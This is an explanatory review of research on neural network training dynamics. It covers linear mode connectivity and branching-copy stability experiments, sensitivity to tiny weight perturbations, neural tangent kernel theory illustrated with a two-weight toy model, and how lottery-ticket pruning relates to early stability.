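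The networks are also far from fully trained when they become stable. ResNet-20 at step 2,000 and VGG-16 at step 1,000 are still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones, though the two ImageNet networks are already closer to their final weights. Two copies that branch at the first stable step end training far apart. The distance between them is more than half the distance a run covers from its first step to its last for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, about half for Inception-v3, and about a quarter for ResNet-50. Every network on the line between the copies is nonetheless about as accurate as the copies themselves.

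Frankle and colleagues also measured the barrier between the copies at the end of each training epoch. When ResNet-20 copies branch at step 0, the barrier rises rapidly as they improve. When they branch at step 2,000, it stays near zero at every epoch, even though the copies move apart and do not come back together.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Branching SGD Trajectories*, Shapira independently varied the number of shared steps and the number of separate steps, using small networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. After an early split on CIFAR-10, the barrier grew with the number of separate steps. After a late enough split, it stayed low even though the copies' weights and predictions kept moving apart. Two copies split from a CIFAR-10 network at about 50% accuracy reached about 70% and remained linearly connected.

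For late splits on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss in the middle of the line was lower than the average of the losses at its endpoints. Shapira takes this as evidence that training has entered an approximately convex basin. That goes a little beyond the data, because convexity has to hold for every pair of points in a region, and the experiment checks only one line per pair of runs.

Iyer, Dziugaite and Rolnick found in *Linear Weight Interpolation Leads to Transient Performance Gains* that networks in the middle of the line sometimes perform significantly better than the copies at either end. But when training continued from these networks, their performance stagnated or got worse, which undid the gain.

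Two copies of a stable network still classify some images differently at the end of training. Frankle and colleagues counted the images on which the copies disagree and found about the same number whichever step the copies branched at, apart from a gradual decline at the latest steps for two variants of ResNet-20. The number showed no relationship to the barrier. So stability determines which linearly connected region a run ends in, but not the point within that region or the network's answers to hard examples.

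### Changing the weights once, without noise

In instability analysis, the copies receive different noise at every step after the split, so a large barrier could come from high sensitivity at step k or from noise that builds up later. The training settings fix the size of the noise, so the experiment can't show whether an unstable network would tolerate a smaller disturbance, or how large a disturbance a stable one can tolerate.

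Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise by training two copies of a network on the same images, in the same order and with the same crops, on hardware set to compute deterministically. Without any intervention, the two copies would finish with identical weights. The researchers made one small change to one copy's weights at a chosen step and trained both copies to the end.

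They used two kinds of change. A batch perturbation points along the gradient of one extra random mini-batch, as if the copy had taken one more training step. A Gaussian perturbation changes the weights at random, with each layer's changes in proportion to its initial scale. They gave the size of each change as an approximate percentage of the length of the initial weight vector. They measured the barrier in training loss instead of test error, at 11 points on the line, and averaged three runs.

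The main experiment trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Changing the initial weights by 0.01% was enough to produce a large barrier at the end of training. Kwok and colleagues then applied changes of that scale to smaller and smaller fractions of the weights. Changing a single weight out of roughly a million still made the two runs end on opposite sides of a barrier. A change that small is well below the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces between runs, so two runs with the same random seed can end in different basins without any deliberate change.

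The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps, led to much lower barriers. The learning rate in these runs warms up from near zero to its peak over the first 2% of training, so much of the gain in stability comes while the learning rate is still low. Stability then continues to increase, and past the halfway point only very large changes, about 10% of the initial scale, left a barrier.

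The direction of a change to the weights matters less at the start of training than later. At initialisation, changes caused high barriers whether they were random or followed a gradient. Later in training, networks tolerated random changes better than changes of the same size along a gradient. Curvature could explain the difference, since a gradient mostly points along the few steep directions, which a random change mostly misses, but Kwok and colleagues did not test this.

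These results change how to read the step numbers from 2020. The size of the disturbance that a network can absorb grows throughout training, so there is probably no moment at which it switches from unstable to stable. Step 2,000 is roughly when that size exceeds the SGD noise for one ResNet-20 with a particular batch size and learning rate. Kwok and colleagues also repeated the 2020 procedure alongside their own, scaling the single change to the size of one step of SGD noise. As expected, the barriers from the single change were a lower bound on those from continuing noise.

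### Why the same change matters early and not late

The two-weight model, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², shows how this can happen. It has no SGD noise, so it can serve as a toy version of the experiment by Kwok and colleagues.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rates

dw₁/dt = 2(1 − w₁w₂)w₂

dw₂/dt = 2(1 − w₁w₂)w₁

Adding the two lines gives the rate of change of the sum s = w₁ + w₂:

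ds/dt = 2(1 − w₁w₂)s

The sum changes at a rate proportional to itself, so it can grow or shrink but never reach zero. Its sign therefore never changes, and gradient flow can't cross the line w₁ = −w₂. Subtracting the two lines gives the same equation for the difference w₁ − w₂ with the opposite sign, so the difference shrinks as long as the product is below 1. A run that starts with a positive sum ends at a solution where both weights are positive, such as (1, 1), and a run that starts with a negative sum ends at one where both are negative.

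A run that starts at (0.001, 0.001), very close to the saddle at the origin, ends at (1, 1) because the sum of the weights is positive. Subtracting 0.003 from the first weight moves the start to (−0.002, 0.001). This changes the starting loss by only a few millionths, but the sum is now negative, and the run ends almost exactly at (−1, −1). The barrier between the two outcomes is 1.

The same change at (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.497, 0.5). The sum of the coordinates is still positive, and the run ends at about (0.9993, 1.0007). The loss halfway between this point and (1, 1) is less than a trillionth, so the barrier is effectively gone.

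The two cases differ in their distance to the dividing line, which is √2·w at the point (w, w). The distance is 0.0014 at (0.001, 0.001) and 0.71 at (0.5, 0.5), so a change must be 500 times as large to alter the outcome from the second point. Two gradient descent steps from there lead to (0.652, 0.652), where the distance is 0.92. As in the ResNet experiments, the size of change needed to alter the outcome grows during training.

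The curvature explains the sensitivity near the origin. The Hessian there has an eigenvalue of −2 along the diagonal (1, 1), so the sum of the weights grows roughly as e²ᵗ while their product is small. This negative curvature lets each run escape the saddle, and it also pushes apart two runs on opposite sides of the dividing line. Ordinary gradient descent behaves the same way. Each step multiplies the sum by 1 + 2η(1 − w₁w₂). With a learning rate of 0.1, this factor stays positive, and the sum keeps its sign, unless the product exceeds 6.

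The model shows that a starting point can be extremely sensitive without any roughness in the landscape, because it lies near a boundary between regions that lead to different solutions. But a real network has no known equivalent of the line w₁ = −w₂, and the model has only two sets of solutions, which mirror each other and compute the same functions. In the ResNet experiments, reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers, so symmetry of that kind probably isn't the main reason barriers separated those runs.

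### How fast the copies separate

Near the origin of the two-weight model, the gap between two runs grows exponentially. Dynamical systems theory predicts the same for a network as long as the gap is small. One step of gradient descent multiplies a small gap by the matrix I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian. This stretches the gap along directions where the curvature is negative or above 2/η. If either kind of stretching continued, the gap would grow like eᵏᵗ over t steps, for some positive rate k known as a Lyapunov exponent.

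Kwok and colleagues looked for this exponential growth in their ResNet-20 runs and didn't find it in either the distance between the copies or the barrier. The curves for changes of different sizes were also nearly indistinguishable, so a change a hundred times larger did not lead to a gap a hundred times larger. They leave open what drives the separation.

Other researchers have found exponential growth at much higher learning rates. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024), small networks trained at a learning rate of 1 had a growth exponent of about 0.33. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports a clear exponential phase for a shallow MNIST network at a learning rate of 10, when the starting points differed by about 10⁻⁸. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*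 (2026) follows up by counting the epochs a network needs to reach 90% validation accuracy at each learning rate. Training was fastest at the learning rates where nearly all starting points had positive exponents.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The ResNet runs had a peak learning rate of 0.1, and the comparison covered all of training. A tiny gap can grow exponentially for a short time, but that growth must slow once the gap is no longer tiny, and a curve drawn over 25,000 steps could easily hide a burst in the first hundred. Results from shallow MNIST networks at extreme learning rates are also weak evidence about the settings that most people use. The safest conclusion is that the gap can grow exponentially early on but does not do so throughout training.

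### Changing the data instead of the noise

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, tested a different source of divergence. They split the training images at random into two halves with equal numbers of each class, made two copies of a network at random initialisation, and trained each copy on one half. They held the SGD noise fixed, so corresponding batches in the two runs had the same classes but different images.

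With batches of 32 images, a difference in the images alone was enough to put deep VGG and ResNet networks into different basins on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks with one hidden layer stayed connected. This agrees with a 2019 result by Nagarajan and Kolter for simple networks trained on separate parts of MNIST, which is the earliest example of linear mode connectivity that Frankle and colleagues cite.

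Hepburn and colleagues explain this by treating different data as another form of gradient noise. They use an existing estimate of the scale of SGD noise,

g = η(N/B − 1)

where η is the learning rate, N the number of training images and B the batch size. For half of MNIST, or 30,000 images, at a learning rate of 0.001, g is about 0.94 with batches of 32 and 0.03 with batches of 1,024. As the formula suggests, larger batches or smaller learning rates lowered the barriers between ResNets on MNIST, and with enough of either the copies became linearly connected again. Deeper ResNets needed more.

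Hepburn and colleagues gave one copy of the network 20% of the images from the first five classes and 80% from the other five, and gave the second copy the rest. The SGD noise also differed between the copies. ResNets trained this way ended in different basins, although they had stayed connected under the same training conditions when the halves were balanced.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, made a much smaller change to the data, but later in training. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights from random initialisation for 9,536 steps, and at step 200 they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch. They paired each of these runs with another that had exactly the same weights up to that step and the same data afterwards. The 24 pairs covered eight random seeds and three kinds of inserted passage: text about a real person, text about an invented one,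 and random characters.

| Comparison of finished GPT-2 models | Barrier (loss on held-out text) | Distance between weights |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one changed row and its twin | 0.148 | 235 |
| Two twins from different seeds | 4.930 | 533 |

Changing one row moved the final weights 44% as far as changing the seed would have, but produced a barrier only 3% as high. The kind of passage made no detectable difference to either number. Fifty steps after the change, models that had seen one of the two fluent passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage, although the weights were still displaced.

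Most of the displacement came in the first half of training. For the passage about the invented person, the distance was 1.4 at step 249, 8.7 at step 299, 220 at step 5,049 and 237 at the end. If the growth between steps 249 and 299 was exponential and had continued at the same rate, the distance would have passed the distance between different seeds about 112 steps later. The distance seems to have grown quickly at first and then more slowly for a long period, though two measurements aren't enough to establish that the early growth was exponential.

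Speck and Shepard conclude that the changed row moves the model within its basin. But a barrier of 0.148 isn't quite zero, since it corresponds to a perplexity about 16% higher than at the endpoints, and the 2-point rule for classification error has no agreed equivalent for language-model loss. They also changed the data at only one step, the first at the full learning rate. The experiment shows that a GPT-2 model can already absorb a small disturbance fairly well after 2% of training, but not when it became able to.

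### Learning rate, optimiser and architecture

The step at which a network becomes stable depends on how it is trained. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues looked for the causes in very simple networks, mostly on MNIST. They trained two copies of each network from the same random weights with different SGD noise.

The experiments began with a single linear layer. Its loss is convex, so the copies should be linearly connected, and they were. When more linear layers were added, the barrier stayed below 0.1 percentage points with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, even with eight layers. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it reached 74 points with eight layers. Stacked linear layers can only compute what a single linear layer can, so the barrier came from how the weights were arranged and trained, not from a more complicated function.

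With one hidden layer and a non-linear activation, the copies stayed connected under SGD. Adam at a high learning rate raised the barrier to 2.9 points, and a warm-up lasting 5% of training lowered it to 0.2. Greater depth, harder datasets and weight sharing, in which a layer applies the same small set of weights to every part of the image, all raised the barrier. Convolutional networks use weight sharing, but the LeNet in the 2020 experiments is fully connected, which may partly explain why it is an exception among the networks tested there.

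Kwok and colleagues tested similar settings on ResNets with their single change and no noise. The two studies' results match for warm-up, Adam and, broadly, architecture, but differ for batch size and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

| Setting | Kwok and colleagues, ResNets on CIFAR-10 | Altıntaş and colleagues, small networks |
|---|---|---|
| Longer warm-up | lower barriers | lower barriers |
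| Wider and shallower network | lower barriers | lower barriers in shallow networks |
| Adam instead of SGD | higher barriers | higher barriers |
| Larger batches | lower in the main text, higher in the appendix | little effect |
| Weight decay | higher in the main text, slightly lower in the appendix | little effect |

The main text and the appendix of *The Butterfly Effect* contradict each other on the last two rows, so that paper can't settle either question. The effect of batch size also depends on the design of the experiment. When two copies see different data, as in the work of Hepburn and colleagues, larger batches reduce the difference between them by giving more accurate gradients. If both copies see identical batches, that difference is absent, and batch size can only affect stability through the path that training takes. Larger batches could therefore help in the first design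 and have little or no effect in the second.

The results for warm-up and learning rate are easier to interpret. Most of the sensitivity is at the beginning of training, and a warm-up keeps the steps small until the network has reached a less sensitive region. The two-weight model would behave the same way with added noise, because smaller kicks near the origin are less likely to carry the weights across the dividing line. Still, no combination that Kwok and colleagues tried removed the instability. A wide, shallow ResNet-8 trained with a warm-up ten times the usual length was more stable than with either the architecture change or the longer warm-up alone, but a small change to its initial weights still led to a barrier.

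### What a barrier near zero leaves open

A branching experiment measures how sensitive the outcome of training is to a disturbance at a given step. The barrier can miss differences that matter for this measurement. Hepburn and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and found no barrier in test loss, yet networks in the middle of the line between them were about 16 percentage points less accurate than the endpoints. They attribute this to overfitting, which had raised the test loss of the endpoints. In a related experiment with networks started from different random weights, the test loss was flat in the middle of the line while the training loss had a clear barrier. Checking training loss and accuracy as well as test loss avoids this mistake.

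The distance between two trained copies is not a good substitute for measuring the loss along the line between them. Kwok and colleagues found that the barrier rises steadily with distance in their ResNet-20 runs. But in the 2020 experiments the distance between copies fell smoothly as the branching step k grew, with no visible change at the step where the networks became stable. Hepburn and colleagues found linearly connected pairs of simple networks whose weight vectors were nearly perpendicular.

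A flat line also gives little information about the surface around it, because it follows only one direction in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights, which is 274,000 for ResNet-20. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the branching experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, and measured sharpness as well as loss along the line. As the copies branched later, the loss barrier disappeared quickly, but a bump in sharpness between them lasted longer. Two networks can therefore have no loss barrier between them and still have a narrower valley between them than at either end. Since noisy training tends to drift away from narrow places, two such networks may be less interchangeable than the flat line suggests.

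Nor does the experiment explain why the sensitivity ends. One suggestion comes from *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which breaks each weight matrix down into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of a pattern, and u and v are its output and input directions, known as singular vectors. The strongest patterns matter most for the network's predictions, and their directions settle earlier in training than those of the others. Linearly connected networks also tend to have similar directions for these patterns. A network plausibly becomes stable once the directions of its strongest patterns stop changing, because copies made after that point start with the same directions and keep them. The evidence so far is correlational. Testing the idea would require changing only those patterns in a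 stable network and checking whether the barrier comes back.

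## What the network has learned by the time the outcome is settled

ResNet-20 becomes stable to SGD noise early in training, well before it is accurate. When it becomes stable, it may already have found most of the features it will use, which are the quantities it computes from an image and combines into an answer. One way to check is to compare real training with a theory of very wide networks, in which the features never change after random initialisation and training only learns how to combine them. In that theory the loss is convex from the first step, so SGD noise can't send two copies of the network into separate basins, even if they are trained from random initialisation.

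### Training with a fixed kernel

While the weights w stay close to their initial values w₀, the network's output f for an input x is close to a linear approximation:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, but it can be a complicated function of x. The entries of ∇f(x; w₀) are fixed features of x, one per weight, and training determines how much each one contributes.

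The neural tangent kernel is the product of these gradients at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w)

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much training on one example changes the network's output for another. A small step of gradient descent on x′ alone, with learning rate η, changes the output for x by about −ηK(x, x′) times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for x′. If the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights are perpendicular, the kernel is zero and the step leaves the output for x almost unchanged.

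Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed formula at random initialisation and stays constant during training. With squared error, the outputs u on the training examples then move towards the targets y according to

du/dt = −K(u − y)

where K is now the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples, and a constant factor goes into the time scale. The error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt), so the network fits the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. A constant kernel makes the whole course of training solvable, as *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains, and connects it to kernel regression. That is a classical method that predicts the answer for a new input from the training answers, using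 the kernel as a measure of similarity.

The usual losses are convex in the outputs, and the linear approximation's outputs are linear in the weights, so the Hessian's error-weighted term is zero and the loss is convex in the weights too. On a straight line between two points, a convex loss never exceeds the higher of the two endpoint losses. If the linear approximation described training, two copies that started from the same random weights and both reached a low loss would therefore always be linearly connected. Copies of ResNet-20 that branch at random initialisation are not, so the linear approximation at initialisation can't describe how the network trains.

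### Why the kernel barely moves in wide networks

In the two-weight model, the output w₁w₂x has gradient (w₂x, w₁x) with respect to the weights, so the kernel is (w₁² + w₂²)xx′. Between the start (0.5, 0.5) and the solution (1, 1), w₁² + w₂² grows from 0.5 to 2, so the kernel is far from constant.

The linear approximation at (0.5, 0.5) gives a bad answer here. For x = 1 it is 0.25 + 0.5Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the weights. Gradient descent on it raises both weights by 0.75 and stops at (1.25, 1.25), where the approximation returns 1. The real network returns 1.5625 at those weights, and its loss is 0.32.

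Adding width fixes this. Take n pairs of weights instead of one:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) x / √n

Let P be the sum of the squared weights and Q the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ, so that the kernel's factor is P/n. If the initial weights have an average square of 1 and the initial output is zero, the factor starts at 2 and Q starts at 0. Gradient flow keeps P² − 4Q² constant, and the network returns 1 for x = 1 only when Q = √n, so the factor ends at 2√(1 + 1/n).

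| Pairs of weights | Kernel factor at the start | Kernel factor at the end | Distance moved, as a share of the initial weights' length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 47% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.01 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.0001 | 0.5% |

With many pairs, each weight has to change only slightly, because all the small changes push the output in the same direction.

The result depends on how the network is scaled. The formula divides by √n, a scaling that theorists chose for this purpose. Networks in practice usually have smaller initial weights instead, and their initial kernel grows without limit as they get wider, according to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022).

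The size of the initial weights also affects how much the kernel changes. A single pair that starts at (10, 0) ends near (10, 0.1), and its kernel factor goes from 100 to 100.02, so large initial weights can keep the kernel nearly constant even when the network isn't wide. A pair that starts at (0.001, 0.001) ends at (1, 1), and its kernel grows a million-fold.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analysed networks with one hidden layer and small initial weights. The neurons first turn towards a few key directions while their weights are still too small to affect the output much. This gives the network a simple set of features learned from the data. But on a simple dataset that Boursier and Flammarion constructed, it also stops the network from ever fitting the data, even with unlimited neurons and training time. Large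 initial weights avoid this problem, but then the features don't change and the network may do poorly on new data.

### Tracking the kernel of ResNet-20

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how far the kernel of an ordinary network moves, and when. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, branched pairs of copies from it at many epochs, and computed the kernel at checkpoints along the original run. To compare two kernels K₁ and K₂ they used

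distance = 1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It ignores overall scale, so it picks up only changes in which examples affect which others. The speed of the kernel is the distance between checkpoints 0.4 epochs apart, divided by 0.4.

The barrier between copies fell close to zero when they branched two to five epochs into training. With the batches of 128 images that Frankle and colleagues used, five epochs is about 1,950 steps, close to their figure of 2,000. The kernel changed quickly over the same few epochs, then kept changing at a low, steady rate. The same pattern appeared when Fort and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so cuts in the learning rate don't explain the slowdown.

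They also tested how much of the network's performance depends on the change in the kernel. They trained ResNet-20 normally up to epoch t, replaced it with its linear approximation at the weights it had reached, and trained that approximation for another 200 epochs. Starting the approximation at t = 0 gives the fixed kernel of the theory. By t = 3 or 4, the kernel had changed enough to cut the test error to a third or less of its value at t = 0. The approximation matched the full network's error after 200 epochs only when t was between about 30 and 90.

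Two features of the design favour the linear approximation. Its training stopped at the point of lowest test error. The original network trained at a constant learning rate of 0.1, so the 200-epoch benchmark probably lacked the improvement that a late cut in the learning rate usually brings. The true matching point could therefore be later than epochs 30 to 90.

The theory behind linearised training assumes infinite width and tiny steps, so linearised training may fall short because real networks have finite width or because they train at high learning rates. To separate these explanations, Fort and colleagues also branched copies from the same checkpoints and trained them as ordinary networks at a learning rate of 0.001, the lowest that converged within 1,000 epochs.

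| Point at which the comparison starts | Linearised against ordinary training at a very low learning rate | Linearised against full training |
|---|---|---|
| First few epochs, while there is still a barrier | clearly worse | much worse |
| After the barrier disappears, up to epoch 30–90 | about equal | worse |
| Later | about equal | about equal |

In the first few epochs, the network's features change even when it trains with tiny steps, so the fixed-kernel account fails. After that, the linear approximation describes slow training well but not training at the usual learning rate. Something about large steps keeps improving the features for tens of epochs after SGD noise has stopped affecting which basin the run ends in.

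The approximation also did less well when Fort and colleagues repeated the test on a WideResNet, a wider network. The linearised model's error again fell only when the linearisation started after a particular epoch, but putting its trained weights back into the real network did not improve the real network's accuracy. The two-weight model fails in the same way at (1.25, 1.25), where the linearised model fits perfectly and the network does not. A low error for the linearised model is therefore evidence about the quality of the features at epoch t, but it doesn't show that the loss surface around that point is nearly convex.

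### The kernel after the early period

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, looked more closely at the slow phase by measuring how far the kernel moved from where it was at step 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000. From each of these steps, the distance rose and then levelled off. The kernel keeps changing but stays within a narrow range of directions, which they call a cone.

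The movement inside the cone matters for accuracy. When training was switched to linearised training at some step and continued to step 10,000, test accuracy was generally higher the later the switch, especially after step 2,000. This agrees with the middle row of the table. In another reported case, the kernel kept changing throughout training and no separate phases appeared, so the two-phase pattern isn't universal.

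Zhou, Yang and colleagues extended this work in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025). Much as Kwok and colleagues did, they added a disturbance of about 10⁻⁷ to the weights of one of two otherwise identical runs. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the disturbance led to a large barrier only if they added it before about step 2,500. For ResNet-20, the cutoff fell between steps 100 and 500, and the kernel's fast phase ended at about the same time.

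These dates don't fit neatly with the others. Frankle and colleagues found VGG-16 stable from step 1,000 under ordinary SGD noise, which should be harder to withstand than a single tiny change. But they measured barriers in classification error, whereas Zhou and colleagues used test loss, which can rise while the error stays flat. For ResNet-20, estimates of when the kernel starts changing more slowly range from a few hundred steps to about 2,000. The early period has no sharp end, and estimates of when it ends depend on what one measures.

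If training became nearly linear at that point, the loss around the solutions should look convex in many directions, not only along the single lines that branching experiments test. David Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, includes a 2022 test of this. Yunis and colleagues branched many copies from one checkpoint, up to 300 for LeNet, and evaluated random mixtures of their final weights. When the copies branched late enough, the mixtures nearly always had a lower training loss than the closest trained copy, while random changes to the trained weights nearly always raised the loss. The copies also spread out in every dimension the researchers could check.

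There is good evidence for a convex region at the end of training. But two local measures of convexity taken during training, one from the Hessian and one from the loss between two possible next updates, showed no change at the step where linear connectivity begins. This is evidence against the simple picture in which the network enters a convex basin at that step and stays there.

### Simple functions come first

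A more realistic theory, related to that of wide networks, covers only early training. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that a network with one hidden layer starts out by learning almost the same function as a linear model of its inputs. This is stronger than linearity in the weights, since it means the network's output is close to a weighted sum of the input values, plus in some cases a term for the input's overall size.

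If only the first layer trains, the theorem needs slightly more neurons than input values, far fewer than earlier kernel results required. It also assumes well-behaved random inputs and full-batch gradient descent. The network matches the linear model for a number of steps proportional to (d log d)/η, where d is the number of input values and η the learning rate. If the data vary enough in every direction, that is long enough for the linear model to converge. The proof shows that the network's kernel is close to the linear model's kernel at random initialisation and stays close during this time. Afterwards the network can leave the fixed-kernel regime.

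In a test with 50 input values and 256 neurons, the losses of the network and the linear model were indistinguishable for the first 1,000 steps. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network continued to improve. Deeper networks trained to tell cats from horses in shrunken CIFAR-10 images also matched a linear model for about 1,000 steps.

This could hold even in a network whose kernel changes fastest at the very beginning, as ResNet-20's does, because the function a network learns first can be predictable while its final basin is not. The theorem has little bearing on ResNet-20 itself, which was trained in a different setting, with large noisy steps. In the two-weight model, runs that start just either side of the dividing line end at opposite solutions, but they learn the same function at nearly the same rate. Two copies of a real network could likewise learn the easy part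 of the task the same way, while small differences in their weights determine how they learn the rest.

### Which patterns the branches share

Yunis compared the weights of branched copies directly by splitting each weight matrix into patterns, each with an output direction u and an input direction v. Yunis ordered the patterns by strength and measured the agreement between patterns in the same position in two copies as |u·u′| × |v·v′|, which is 1 if both directions match and 0 if either pair of directions is perpendicular.

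The experiments covered an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model, with copies branched at several points in the first five epochs. Copies with no barrier agreed in their strongest patterns and hardly at all in the others. Copies with a barrier did not agree even in the strongest ones. As a control, Yunis compared copies that came from different random initialisations but branched at the same epoch and then saw the same data in the same order. These had a barrier and no agreement, so the shared patterns don't come from the architecture and the data alone. (The measure compares neurons by position, so two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would also score low.)

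An example shows why the strongest patterns could matter for the straight line between two copies. Suppose one copy has the matrix 10p + q and the other 10p + r, where p, q and r are patterns of equal size. The midpoint is 10p + 0.5q + 0.5r, which keeps the strong pattern and halves the minor ones. If the strong patterns differ, as in 10p and 10s, the midpoint is 5p + 5s, which halves both. When Yunis removed the weaker half of the patterns from every matrix except the last, the networks performed almost as well as before, while removing the stronger half did much more damage. This would also explain how two copies can be far apart and still be linearly connected, since most of the distance would lie in patterns that matter little.

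### Correlation and cause

In the experiments of Fort and colleagues, the barrier, the speed at which the kernel changes and the advantage of ordinary over linearised training all fall together. This does not show that the outcome settles because the kernel does. The comparison plots each quantity at successive epochs of the same kind of run, and any two quantities that start high and level off within a few epochs will seem to fall together. Training loss, for example, also drops steeply at first.

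A kernel that stays exactly constant guarantees that there is no barrier, but there can also be no barrier when the kernel changes. In ResNet-20, the kernel kept changing after the barrier had disappeared. In the two-weight model, the run from (0.5, 0.5) is robust to small changes from the start, although its kernel still has to grow fourfold.

The results for two architectures are somewhat better evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that sensitivity ends much later in VGG-16 than in ResNet-20, and that the kernel's change slows at about the time sensitivity ends. But a third factor, such as the learning rate relative to the curvature, could set both times. A better test would be to lengthen the warm-up, which lowers barriers, and check whether the kernel settles correspondingly earlier.

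At epoch 4, when copies would otherwise have ended up linearly connected, Yunis added random noise of increasing size to the weights, up to 2.5 times the length of the weights themselves. As the noise grew, the barrier returned and the agreement between the strongest patterns disappeared at the same time. Because this happened at a fixed point in training, the link between the two can't be explained by both merely changing on the same schedule. But the noise affected every pattern in almost every weight matrix, so it could have moved the copies into different basins in some other way and destroyed the agreement as a side effect.

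## Changing the early state: pruning, noise and altered data

Many properties of a network settle in the first few epochs, so measuring them during an ordinary run can't show which ones matter for the result. To find out, researchers change the weights or the data at an early step, let training finish, and compare the accuracy with that of an unchanged run. Full-sized networks are poor subjects for these experiments because they have enough spare capacity to recover from most changes. A pruned network, in which most weights are fixed at zero, can be as accurate as the full one, but its accuracy drops visibly if its early weights are wrong. Much of the evidence therefore comes from research on pruning.

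### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Engineers can often remove 90% of a trained network's weights and restore its accuracy with a little more training, but training such a sparse network from the start usually gives a worse result. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin proposed that the result depends on which weights remain. They hypothesised that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from the same initial weights, can match the full network's accuracy in no more steps. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket because its random initial weights happened to be good ones.

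They found such subnetworks with iterative magnitude pruning. In the general form that Frankle and colleagues introduced in 2020, it works as follows:

1. Train the full network from random weights for k steps and save the checkpoint Wₖ.
2. Train from there to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest absolute values by fixing them at zero.
4. Rewind the other weights, which means resetting them to their values in Wₖ.
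5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until few enough weights remain, then train the result to the end.

In the original version, k was 0. Eight rounds leave 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, of the weights and require nine training runs, including the last. The procedure therefore saves no computation, and it identifies a good subnetwork only after training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes finding these subnetworks before training as still impractical, although the idea has influenced later pruning methods.

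The list of removed weights, called the mask, carries information from the end of training back to step k. Suppose a network's five weights are 0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.5 at step k and 0.9, −0.6, 0.8, 0.05 and −0.7 at the end. Pruning removes the fourth weight, the smallest at the end, and rewinding the others gives 0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.5. Pruning by size at step k would instead have removed the third weight, which grows eightfold by the end.

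On MNIST, both the mask and the initial values mattered. Frankle and Carbin kept the mask of a winning ticket that retained 21% of the network's weights and drew new random initial values for those weights. The original ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the redrawn version and was half a percentage point more accurate.

The method failed on larger networks. When Frankle and colleagues rewound the weights to step 0, the pruned ResNet-20 reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the full network and 88.6% for a randomly pruned one. The pruned VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 fell short of their full networks by 2.8, 2.4 and 2.4 points, and giving them new initial weights made almost no difference.

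### Subnetworks match when they are stable

Frankle and colleagues then applied their branching test to the pruned networks. All the subnetworks that failed at step 0 were also unstable at that step. Rewinding to slightly later in training fixed both problems, and it did so at about the same step for each.

| Network | Accuracy lost when rewinding to step 0 | Subnetwork stable and matching from | Full network stable from |
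|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 16.8% of weights | 3.2 points | step 500 | step 2,000 |
| VGG-16, 1.5% of weights | 2.8 points | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 points | epoch 5 | epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 points | epoch 6 | epoch 28 |

The subnetworks became stable no later than the full networks, and much earlier on ImageNet. Randomly pruned subnetworks of the same size stayed unstable and inaccurate at every rewinding step, except in LeNet, where the barrier was small but the accuracy still fell short. Stable subnetworks were also easier to optimise. In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, only the stable ones reached zero training error.

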